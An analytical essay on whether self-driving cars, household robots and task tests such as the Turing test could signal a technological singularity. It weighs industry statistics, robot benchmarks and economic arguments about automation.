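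Musk has made similar announcements before. Lee, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, recalls that in November 2023 Musk called supervised FSD "much safer" than human drivers and said that V12 would greatly exceed human safety even without supervision. In January 2025 he praised data gathered by drivers, in which highway miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 to 724 in about half a year. "This is what exponential improvement looks like," he wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two data points aren't enough to show that a rise is exponential. That July, Fortune (2025) reported that a tracker using data from drivers showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles for the newest version. The January figure covered only highways, so the two may not be comparable, but the later one is hardly evidence of runaway improvement.

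Miles between interventions is a poor measure for detecting a singularity because it is the reciprocal of a failure rate. If a car fails 10 times in 10,000 miles and engineers remove one of those failures every year, the distance between failures rises from 1,000 miles to 2,000 after five years, 5,000 after eight and 10,000 after nine. After ten years it becomes infinite, as a quantity growing hyperbolically does at a finite date, but the engineers have made the same modest progress every year. Once the car has stopped making mistakes, it cannot improve any further on this measure, and it could still have no ability at all outside driving.

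The part of V15 that interprets camera images of the road is a better reason to take the system seriously. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its humanoid robot, Optimus. Perception that works in both a car and a robot is more general than perception built for lanes and traffic lights. But it is still only perception, and the 25-fold figure doesn't measure how well it works outside driving.

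FSD in customers' cars also remains a supervised system, which affects all of its safety statistics. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which sets out the company's evidence for exemptions from European rules, uses incidence rate ratios. A ratio of 0.25 means that FSD (Supervised) has an event rate 75% below the comparison group's. In one highway study, the comparison group is people driving Teslas manually with the active safety features on. A low ratio is good news for road safety, but it measures the machine and an attentive human together, and the human may have intervened in the hardest cases.

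### Maps, lasers and people on call

Waymo's cars carry no supervising driver, so they are much stronger evidence. However, their engineers have reduced how much the cars must understand by giving them detailed maps made in advance, and by adding radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to their cameras. People have long disputed whether a car can do without lidar. Musk has called the technology a fool's errand, and Waymo's chief executive wishes good luck to anyone who tries to manage without it, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* (2026).

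*Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a vision system for an autonomous car that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign because someone had stuck a few pieces of tape on it. A person would have noticed that speed limit signs aren't red. A car with a map that marks the stop sign can still stop, even if its vision system is no better at recognizing signs. Likewise, lidar can detect something solid in the road even when the software can't identify it.

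Brooks also explains why passing a human test can mislead. When a person passes, we can safely assume they have related abilities that weren't tested, because people who have the tested ability nearly always have the others. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether a candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. We can't make that assumption about a machine, so its pass is evidence of a much narrower competence.

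In unclear situations, a Waymo car can send a request for help to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had needed more help. Its chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. Waymo's ratio shows that its cars handle almost everything themselves, but people are still available when general understanding would matter most.

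Law and money also affect when driverless cars arrive. Tesla needs exemptions in Europe for functions its American customers already use, and V15 runs only on cars with Tesla's newer computer. A government could ban driverless cars even if superhuman machines were common, or license mediocre ones decades before any such machine existed, so the number of driverless cars on the road depends partly on such decisions.

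### Do the rare cases need general intelligence?

Defenders of the milestone can accept all this and reply that what matters is how a car handles difficult driving. In the debate under Englander's *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), one commenter argued that the real difficulty is deciding what to do when it is snowing and there is an object the car can't recognise, not recognising objects in snow. A car that brakes for everything unfamiliar will give a slow and frustrating ride, but one that doesn't will eventually hit someone. The commenter predicted that cars could not match a sober human's safety until they handled such cases correctly. Another participant thought driving was a limited task because a car doesn't really interact with people or objects except to avoid hitting them.

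The record since then favours the second view on safety. In 127 million miles, Waymo's cars have encountered many unusual situations and seriously injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. They don't get drunk or look at their phones, and their caution and quick reactions can make up for weak understanding.

But the first commenter was right about what remains. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any person would have known to stay put. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the same city. Waymo's software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote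 worker, which a driver who understood what a power cut was would not have needed. So many requests came at once that they piled up, and cars stood blocking the streets.

Other failures had little to do with unusual situations. Also in December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, although the rule about school buses is in every American driver's handbook. Failing to follow a familiar rule reliably is a different fault from lacking general intelligence, and a crash count doesn't distinguish between them.

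So the reply holds only for a stricter milestone, a car that handles rare cases alone and on any road. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, thinks this does require general intelligence. According to 新浪网, he wrote in August 2026 that affordable Level 5 driving needs AGI first, then real-time reasoning and cheap, efficient chips, and is at least five to ten years away. Musk replied with a clown emoji. If Welinder is right, Level 5 is AI-complete and would be good evidence of AGI, but it would be useless as an early warning because the cars would arrive years after AGI.

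Some sceptics now cite the lack of fully self-driving cars as evidence that superintelligence hasn't arrived. After Musk announced that it had, the AI researcher Yann LeCun retorted that such cars don't exist yet, the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported. *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports his joke that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis that carry passengers every day seem to contradict LeCun's claim, unless "fully" means something close to Level 5.

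On that reading, LeCun has a good argument against anyone who says machines already surpass people at everything. Vinge's stronger definition, creatures that surpass us in every intellectual and creative respect, would arguably include the judgement a driver uses. The argument is weaker against Good's intelligence explosion, because a superhuman designer of machines might never have learned to drive, or might run too slowly and cost too much to put in a car.

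## Robots that do housework

Housework requires a robot to handle objects, many of them soft, wet or breakable, whereas a self-driving car succeeds largely by not touching anything. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, explains that handling objects is harder because it requires more precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

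### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard, such as playing chess, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as picking up a chess piece, are often hard for them. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives examples. The computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s needed a person to move its pieces, and so did AlphaGo when it beat a Go champion twenty years later. Language models can now solve mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answers with a pencil.

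The company's explanation starts with evolution. Our ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so we handle objects without conscious effort and underestimate how much work it takes. We also can't explain to a programmer how we do it, just as a violinist can't teach someone to play by describing it.

Mitch Kapor's argument that machines can't pick up tacit knowledge from text has held up poorly in conversation tests, but it is stronger for physical skills, since nobody writes down how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence concludes that Moravec's paradox comes from a shortage of data. If so, machines could become good at chores once someone has recorded enough examples, without any great advance in general intelligence.

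Some physical skills are easier for machines than others. In *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (2026), Fung notes that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But Fung thinks that folding a crumpled T-shirt would be a better test of readiness for everyday life. The contents of a laundry basket vary much more than the surface of a running track.

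### Coffee, care and a silver bodysuit

The simplest household test is named after Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. According to the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, a machine passes if it can make coffee in any randomly chosen home. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and then work out how to use a coffee maker it had never seen. The institute treats this as a special case of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many human jobs machines can do.

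That short description leaves out how many homes the robot must visit and how long it may take. Nobody can test the robot in every home, but a sample would be enough. A robot that succeeds in 95% of homes has a 0.95ⁿ chance of succeeding in n homes in a row, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot can make coffee in at least 95% of homes.

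In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Rodney Brooks proposes a much more demanding test. He would replace the Turing test with two jobs that a machine must do as well as we could expect of a person. One is to look after an ageing man in his own home for ten or twenty years. The robot has to tidy up, knowing that a used tissue on the floor needs different treatment from a sock, and it may have to cook. It also has to tell relatives from strangers at the door, and work out what "the red thing over there" means when the man starts to forget nouns.

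Brooks also considers handling people far more complex than handling things. To help Rodney out of bed or off the toilet, the robot has to support a frail, unsteady body that moves on its own. It has a split second to choose a movement that will work and won't frighten him, and discussing it with him gets harder as his language declines. If the robot notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret.

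In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, proposed fifteen narrower tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He complained that robot competitions featured fighting when people want robots to do their chores. He demonstrated the tasks himself in a silver bodysuit.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever handle | Self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
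| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. In one gold-medal task, someone dropped a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's hand, and the robot had to get the right key into the lock and turn it without putting the ring down. In another, the robot was given an unbuttoned dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and had to fix the sleeve, hang the shirt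 properly on a hanger and fasten at least one button. Holson thought the shirt task was three to ten years away.

### One load of laundry

Folding is only a small part of doing the laundry. One reader of Holson's post listed 13 steps, from hunting around the house for a child's socks to putting each person's clothes back where they like them. Robots do much better at some of these than at others:

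1. Collecting the clothes. Physical Intelligence's robots have put clothes into laundry baskets in homes that were not in their training data, though Rivière and Denain say that they often fail on the first try.
2. Washing and drying. The robot has to sort the load, add detergent, and set the controls on machines that differ from house to house. Rivière and Denain list unfamiliar appliance controls among the problems that remain open even for the best laundry robots.
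3. Folding. A person operates the robot by remote control through the same short action hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate it. This copes well with cloth, which can bunch up in countless ways. Holson points out that folding also happens to suit current robots, since a simple pinching grip and a precision of one to three centimetres are enough, and a camera can see whether the towel is flat.
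4. Hanging up a shirt. A hand has to go down the sleeve to turn it the right way out. Physical Intelligence did not attempt this because its robot's gripper is too wide to fit.

Small failure rates also add up over a long chore. If a robot gets each of 13 steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it finishes 51% of loads. At 99% per step, it finishes 88%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, so the ability to recover may matter more than a steadier grip.

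### What the medals measured

Holson expected the hardest events to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months. The company's own post describes ten. Its robot also peeled an orange, but the company does not count this because the robot used a metal tool and the rules forbid tools. IHMC Robotics had already won the bronze medal for doors with a time of 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics, a start-up that makes a wheeled home robot, won the bronze for rolling socks.

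Physical Intelligence did not follow all of Holson's conditions. It used a stationary robot for some tasks, and its robot picked the key up from a table. When Holson announced a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he listed the key dropped into a single hand as still unclaimed, along with the dress shirt, the unaided orange and the self-closing push door.

Holson had picked tasks that he thought would force engineers to go beyond robots that rely on cameras and simple grippers, but the robots completed most of them without the new ability he was looking for. He assumed, for example, that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. A camera near the fingers shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model learns from video how hard to press. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated"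 this approach.

A medal also requires only one success on video. Physical Intelligence disclosed that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, after less than nine hours of recorded practice for most tasks. At that rate, a robot has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Even a robot with a 10% success rate would probably succeed at least once in seven tries.

Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday, makes the same complaint about the industry in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). He says viewers usually don't know how many attempts a demonstration took or what the conditions were, so nobody can compare companies fairly. Holson dropped his rule against sped-up footage for the second round, joking that it was impossible to make robot companies comply.

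Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoid robots opening doors, hanging up clothes and making a bed, all in under two minutes. The video is good evidence that the robots could do this once, in that room. We need trials that count failures to find out how often they would succeed in someone else's bedroom.

### Epoch AI's grades

Rivière and Denain tried to distinguish what robots can do in a demonstration from what they can do reliably. They defined each task, reviewed the evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new settings, and gave the task one of five grades: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment or production deployment. In February 2026, none of their six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory.

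| Task | Grade | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | All parts of the job, some in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded dishwashers, wiped counters | One robot doing the whole job |
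| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag, opened an outdoor bin | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured from a watering can | Keeping water off the leaves and floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, made a sandwich | Complete pasta or salad recipes, learning new dishes |

Picking items in warehouses, by contrast, had reached production, with reliability above 99%. The robot arms work in a place designed around them, whereas a household robot has to cope with whatever furniture and crockery its owner buys. A company called DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard, but those towels are much more alike than the contents of a family's laundry basket.

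Robots were two to ten times slower than people at most chores, and about twenty times slower at folding an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't think this matters much at home, because the owner can do something else while the robot works. Price matters more. They estimated that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000, which a household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover in about two years. Figure's humanoid cost $130,000 and 1X's Neo $20,000. *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for an $8,000 laundry-folding robot.

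### Homes the robots had not seen

Companies ran more informative trials later in the year. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots had to do three jobs:

- tidy a living room by putting away all of its 13 to 15 toys
- fold towels completely and put them in a basket
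- make a bed, with the pillows and the edge of the quilt in the top third and the quilt flat

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Figure gave no credit for partly finished jobs and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. An otherwise identical version of the model, without pretraining on the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded 9% of the time. This supports Physical Intelligence's view that much of the difficulty is a shortage of data.

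The homes and the objects were new to the robots, but the three jobs weren't, because Figure had trained the model on each of them elsewhere. A person can do much more in an unfamiliar house. Other roboticists say the model can't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is difficult to reconcile with a sixfold improvement in homes it had never entered, unless they mean generalising to new chores. The robots were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one of Figure's videos, a robot took more than five minutes to handle four towels.

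On 4 December 2026, the robotics company Sunday reported on a test of its Memo robot with customers. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, says the robot went to 20 homes chosen from a waiting list, with no extra training for any of them. Over several weeks it handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions, and no hardware broke. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

That last figure is a share of working time, so we can't tell from it how many sessions needed a person. Sunday said that interventions lasted less than three minutes on average. If the sessions averaged an hour, 0.2% of the total would be about 15 minutes, which means at least five interventions, or one for every 24 sessions. That would still be an impressive record for a robot in strangers' homes. But the trial covered only folding clothes, and the 0.2% figure doesn't measure how well Memo did it, though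 in July Sunday had claimed a success rate above 99% for folding in unfamiliar homes.

Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a much worse result from Stanford University's AI Index, in which robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. With results ranging from 12% to 99%, the date on which robots "can do housework" depends heavily on which chores count and how much help is allowed. Some companies are already trying to sell the service, including one in San Francisco that is betting on humanoid house cleaners, described in Frandino (2026), *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* But in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years. Holson's estimate for home robots has fallen from at least 15 years to at least six.

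### Clever hands and clever minds

Housework could easily give a false positive as a test for the singularity. The new robots are far more flexible than a dishwasher, which nobody takes for a sign of the singularity, but they learn largely by imitating people. With enough recordings, a robot could probably keep an ordinary house in order while being unable to do much else. Brooks's warning about machines that pass human tests, which he repeated to Scientific American when a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, applies equally to housework.

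Brooks's eldercare robot would be much harder to build without general intelligence, because much of the job is judgement about people. If one did the job well for ten years, it would be strong evidence of AGI. But Brooks asks only that it be as good as a person, and competent robot carers might become common without any superhuman intelligence existing.

The test can also give a false negative, since a superhuman mind without good hands would fail it. Today's language models already show a mild version of this problem. Researchers at Anthropic found that the models handled objects far better when they supervised a separate system, trained to turn camera images into arm movements, than when they controlled a robot arm directly. The pair still did worse than the movement system alone, although the best models came close and could help with tasks it couldn't manage by itself. Brooks doesn't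 seem to think general intelligence requires hands. The other job in his replacement for the Turing test is to plan a hospital dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one, and he says the machine needs no body for it.

Roboticists have used clumsy robots as evidence that superhuman AI is far off. Andrew Davison, a computer vision researcher at Imperial College London, gave a short talk about the singularity at a robotics summit in Berlin in 2011. In *Singularity Indicators*, he reports that most of the group were highly sceptical that superhuman AI was close. They saw no solution in sight for problems such as handling everyday objects, and did not think more computing power would bring it much nearer. Davison himself suspected that general AI might be "just a question of scale" and that the software could fall into place fairly easily once the hardware existed.

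The roboticists were right that manipulation would take a long time, but Moravec's paradox undermines the conclusion they drew from it. If handling objects is harder for machines than reasoning, we should expect machines to master reasoning first, so their clumsiness is weak evidence of how close a superhuman reasoner is. Davison's guess seems more plausible now than it did then, because pretraining on large amounts of data has improved both language models and robots.

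A better argument for paying attention to robots is that a singularity has to change the physical world. Ulam recalled talk of a point after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. If machines did all the thinking while people still did all the cooking, building and nursing, much of ordinary life would still be familiar. An intelligence explosion would also need chips and power stations, and if only people could build them, it could go no faster than people could work.

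Robots are worth watching for signs of the singularity, but housework is a poor test. People can carry out a machine's instructions, and companies can redesign factories around simple robots, while nobody will redesign a home that way. Rivière and Denain find that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for industrial work. So a rapid physical transformation would probably appear in warehouses and factories first, and robots that can do household tasks such as changing a duvet cover might come quite late.

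Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at designing machines, and a household robot is a machine. If a system said to meet this definition did not produce one soon, that would be little reason to doubt the claim, because the system might not have tried or might be waiting for parts. But if it had spent years trying, with plenty of money and a well-equipped workshop, and still could not produce a robot that hangs up a shirt, we would have good reason to doubt that it met the definition.

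## The objection that these tests show automation and not a break

Conversation, driving and housework are all things that people already do, so a machine that passes one of these tests has shown at best that it can do what a person can. This leads to an objection that applies to all three tests, however strict the judges or long the trials:

1. A singularity is a discontinuity, a break in the rate or kind of change.
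2. When a machine passes a task test, we learn that it matches people at that task.
3. A machine can match people at a task while change goes on in the familiar way, since machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries.
4. So a pass does not show that a singularity has arrived.

The objection is only that passing these tests would not prove the singularity had arrived. A pass could still be a symptom of an approaching singularity, as Vinge thought the automation of increasingly high-level jobs would be.

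The first premise also depends on the definition of the singularity. Kurzweil's singularity is a period of very fast change with no particular break, so he could reject the premise. He would then have to say how much automation is enough, and automating any single task probably would not be enough.

### Riches without superhumanity

The clearest source for the first premise is a parenthetical remark in Vinge's 1993 discussion of von Neumann. Vinge wrote that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

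Vinge cites *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book by the biologist Gunther Stent, subtitled *A View of the End of Progress*. In Vinge's version of that future, people have very powerful hardware, but no machine ever wakes up. They would probably regard it as a golden age, and progress would stop. Vinge notes that Stent himself said transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast. A world full of driverless taxis and laundry robots could easily be the future Stent predicted rather than Vinge's singularity.

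Nick Szabo doesn't believe in the singularity, but he too arrived at the third premise. In a 2011 blog post, he described how machines had taken over human thinking piece by piece: first arithmetic, then Boolean logic, then accounting and linear algebra, then typesetting. Each piece had its own period of exponential growth, but intelligence in general had none. Around 1900, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one a person does, and this rarely bothers anybody.

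Szabo expected the process to continue until specialised software did nearly all intellectual work. He said there would be no point when a mass of people suddenly became obsolete, and compared the situation to a frog in slowly heating water. Horses fared badly when engines replaced them because they owned nothing, but people would end up living on dividends from the machines they owned, or earning money from jobs where customers want a human being, such as sport and nail salons.

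One reader answered that this was not very far from what some believers in the singularity expect, which seems right. Ulam described the singularity as a point beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form, and they would hardly be doing so if people did almost no intellectual work. Szabo's gradualism is about how the change happens. Someone could accept it fully and still call the result a singularity, though they would struggle to put a date on it.

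History suggests that familiar kinds of change can be very large. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered much less. His readers sent in long lists of things he had left out, so the comparison depends heavily on who chooses the inventions. One reader pointed out that the share of American workers who were farmers fell from 49% in 1880 to 2.6% in 2000. The reader meant this as evidence of rapid progress, but it also supports the objection, because machines took over most of the work in the country's most common occupation without a singularity following.

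### How much one task is worth

Suppose that tasks taking up 5% of working hours can be automated at no cost, and that the people who did them are equally useful in other work. People used to spend 95 of every 100 working hours on the remaining tasks and now spend all 100 on them. Output rises by about 5.3% (100/95 ≈ 1.053). If this takes ten years, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher during that time and then returns to its old rate.

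By the same formula, the move off the farm, which freed 46% of the workforce over 120 years, also added about half a percentage point a year. This estimate is crude, since it treats a share of workers as a share of hours and ignores everything else that changed. Still, by this measure, a decade in which machines took over 5% of all work would be about as disruptive as an ordinary decade of the twentieth century.

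Driving could plausibly account for that 5%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 26.7% of civilian workers had to drive for their jobs in 2024, including people who only drive between appointments. Those workers would have to spend nearly a fifth of their working time driving for it to fill 5% of all working hours. According to the Commerce Department's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, 15.5 million Americans, or one worker in nine, had jobs in 2015 that driverless vehicles could affect to some degree. If those workers did all the driving, it would have to take up about 45% of their time to reach 5% of all working hours. That seems high, so 5% may be an overestimate.

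GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, so it misses most housework. A robot that folds a family's laundry adds its own price to GDP, but the hours it saves add nothing unless someone spends them on paid work. GDP does include paid care. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), home health and personal care aides are the largest American occupation, with 4.3 million of 155.5 million jobs, or 2.8%, not counting aides whom households employ directly. If Rodney Brooks's eldercare robot existed and replaced all of these aides, the same calculation would give a rise in output of less than 3%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because aides earn less than the average worker.

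A technology can change people's lives without being a singularity, as antibiotics did. Output isn't the only thing that matters, and a robot that let an old man stay in his own home might change his life more than any other machine he had owned. But that alone wouldn't show that a singularity had arrived.

### The slowest stage

The 5% calculation assumes that nothing else limits output. Software is a good place to check that assumption, because generative AI has gone further there than in most other work.

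In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

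Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, the rise in commits is 140%, so the fairer comparison is between 140% for commits and 30% for releases, which makes the gap a little smaller.

Demirer and his colleagues attribute the gap to what economists call weak links. People still have to review the new code, merge it and prepare the release, and they work no faster than before. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes.

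A simplified, single-stage version of such a model shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on the later stages, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where the −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If H stays at 1 while the amount of code grows, the results are:

| Code written | Software produced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
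| 2 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| unlimited | 1.26 |

Even an infinite supply of code raises output by only 26%. That figure depends on the equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, but output always has a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1 and human effort is fixed. Companies can raise the ceiling by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, and Demirer recommends something like this in Eastwood's article.

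Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that more new apps had appeared overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether this is because the apps were poor or because people take time to discover new software.

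These results fit the objection well, since machines became far better at a skilled task and the final output changed by an unremarkable amount. But they cover public code and apps, and leave out most software that companies write for their own use. They also describe a period when people still handled the later stages, which could change.

### Tasks that need a general mind

One reply is to reject the second premise, that passing a test shows only that the machine can do that task. If the task is AI-complete, passing also shows that the machine has general human-level intelligence, because no machine without it could do the task.

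The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", a label in computer science for problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for a whole class. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, which sums up an AI-complete problem as "just too hard". Its examples were human-level vision and language understanding.

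Yampolskiy tries to turn this slang into mathematics. He imagines a "Human Oracle" that can do anything that at least one human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- The Human Oracle can solve it.
- Every other problem that the Oracle can solve can be translated into it efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that does not explode as the problem grows.

Yampolskiy proves that the Turing test qualifies by turning any problem that people can solve into a question for the hidden witness. The interrogator expects the solution as the answer, so a machine that could always pass would be able to solve all such problems. Chess fails the second condition because a chessboard can hold only a limited amount of information. Programming is at least as hard as the Turing test, since one could ask for a program that replies to a remark as a person would. Yampolskiy calls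 programming AI-hard rather than AI-complete because some programming tasks may be beyond any human.

The proof holds for a test in which the interrogator may ask anything and the machine never fails. Real tests include only a few questions, and most interrogators in the San Diego study used theirs for small talk. Similarly, a road sign could in theory tell drivers to turn left if 91 is a prime number, and a car that obeyed every possible sign like this would need to know a great deal of mathematics. No real road has such signs, so a car can have an excellent record without that ability. The hardest questions a task could contain are what make it AI-complete, but a machine can pass without being able to answer them if they never come up.

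*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that an unintelligent machine could in theory pass the Turing test consistently, for instance by looking up its replies in an unimaginably large table. Any test based only on behaviour has the same weakness. Nobody could build that table, so this matters less in practice than the shortage of hard questions.

Defenders of the reply can fairly complain that people always say this after a machine succeeds. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed in 2004 that once a machine has solved a problem, people stop treating the solution as a sign of intelligence. But the experts who called a task AI-complete may also have been wrong, so we have to look at what else the machine can do.

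Even if the reply succeeds and some strict test does reveal a general mind, that mind would be equal to ours, and Vinge's singularity requires a superior one. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a human equivalent, they could build something more intelligent "shortly thereafter". That prediction may be right, but it needs evidence that the test doesn't provide.

### Specialists and generalists

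Szabo would have objected to the reply for a different reason. He expected specialised programs to beat any general intelligence in the marketplace, and thought it would be "very far from a close contest". On his view, even if a general mind were possible, no one would use it for work.

His first reason was economic: the division of labour had made modern economies rich, and he thought it would apply equally to software. His second was mathematical and drew on AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly general learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer can run AIXI. A time-limited version exists, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the environment it has to learn about. A program that starts with good assumptions about its particular problem can be exponentially faster.

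The pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with him in the comments, arguing that a general learner would specialise as it went along, because each observation would rule out some of the worlds it might be in. It also wouldn't have to outdo every specialist, only earn enough to pay for the resources it used. People, whom gwern called "absurdly inefficient general purpose intelligences", already operate all those specialised tools, often with no idea how a tool works, and run it to see what happens. Gwern saw no reason why a general program couldn't learn to do that as well as people, and then better.

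Szabo replied that people aren't really general. He described them as collections of special-purpose techniques, some inherited and others learned from parents, schools and jobs. Another commenter agreed with him about AIXI, saying that any version that could run would need shortcuts, and that more specialised ones usually perform better.

Szabo's forecast was wrong in its strong form. The same general-purpose language model can now hold a conversation, solve olympiad problems and write software, and companies sell it for all three. The agents in Demirer's study included Claude and Codex, which run on models of this kind. Szabo's mathematical point still stands, but it has little to do with the machines that people built, because a language model starts with an enormous record of what people have already worked out, while AIXI starts from nothing.

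A weaker form of the forecast still holds, because specialised programs outperform general models at many single tasks, such as chess, arithmetic and, in Anthropic's tests, controlling a robot. But a general model can use a chess program or a calculator, which is what gwern had in mind.

This weakens the third premise but does not overturn it. Szabo's history of automation was reassuring partly because machines took over one operation at a time, and automating typesetting did not help automate linear algebra. A general model can improve at hundreds of tasks in the same month, so past automation is a poorer guide to what comes next. But the tools in the coding study were also general models, and their output still had to go through the same human reviewers.

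### A break that nobody notices

A singularity might look gradual to the people living through it. A reader of Nordmann's essay who signed himself Christophe thought in 2009 that several singularities had already happened in his lifetime, and that people had missed them because they were in the middle of them. His examples were the pocket calculator, the web, plastics, skateboards and new kinds of glue. He wrote that even the brightest people could not have worked out beforehand what would follow.

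This reply is an objection to the first premise, at least if "discontinuity" means a break that people would notice at the time. Its examples give it little support, because if a new glue can cause a singularity, so can almost any invention with surprising consequences, and there is nothing left to test for. Szabo accepted that similar cases, such as the spread of literacy after the 1440s, had changed society in ways nobody foresaw, but he saw no reason to call them singularities.

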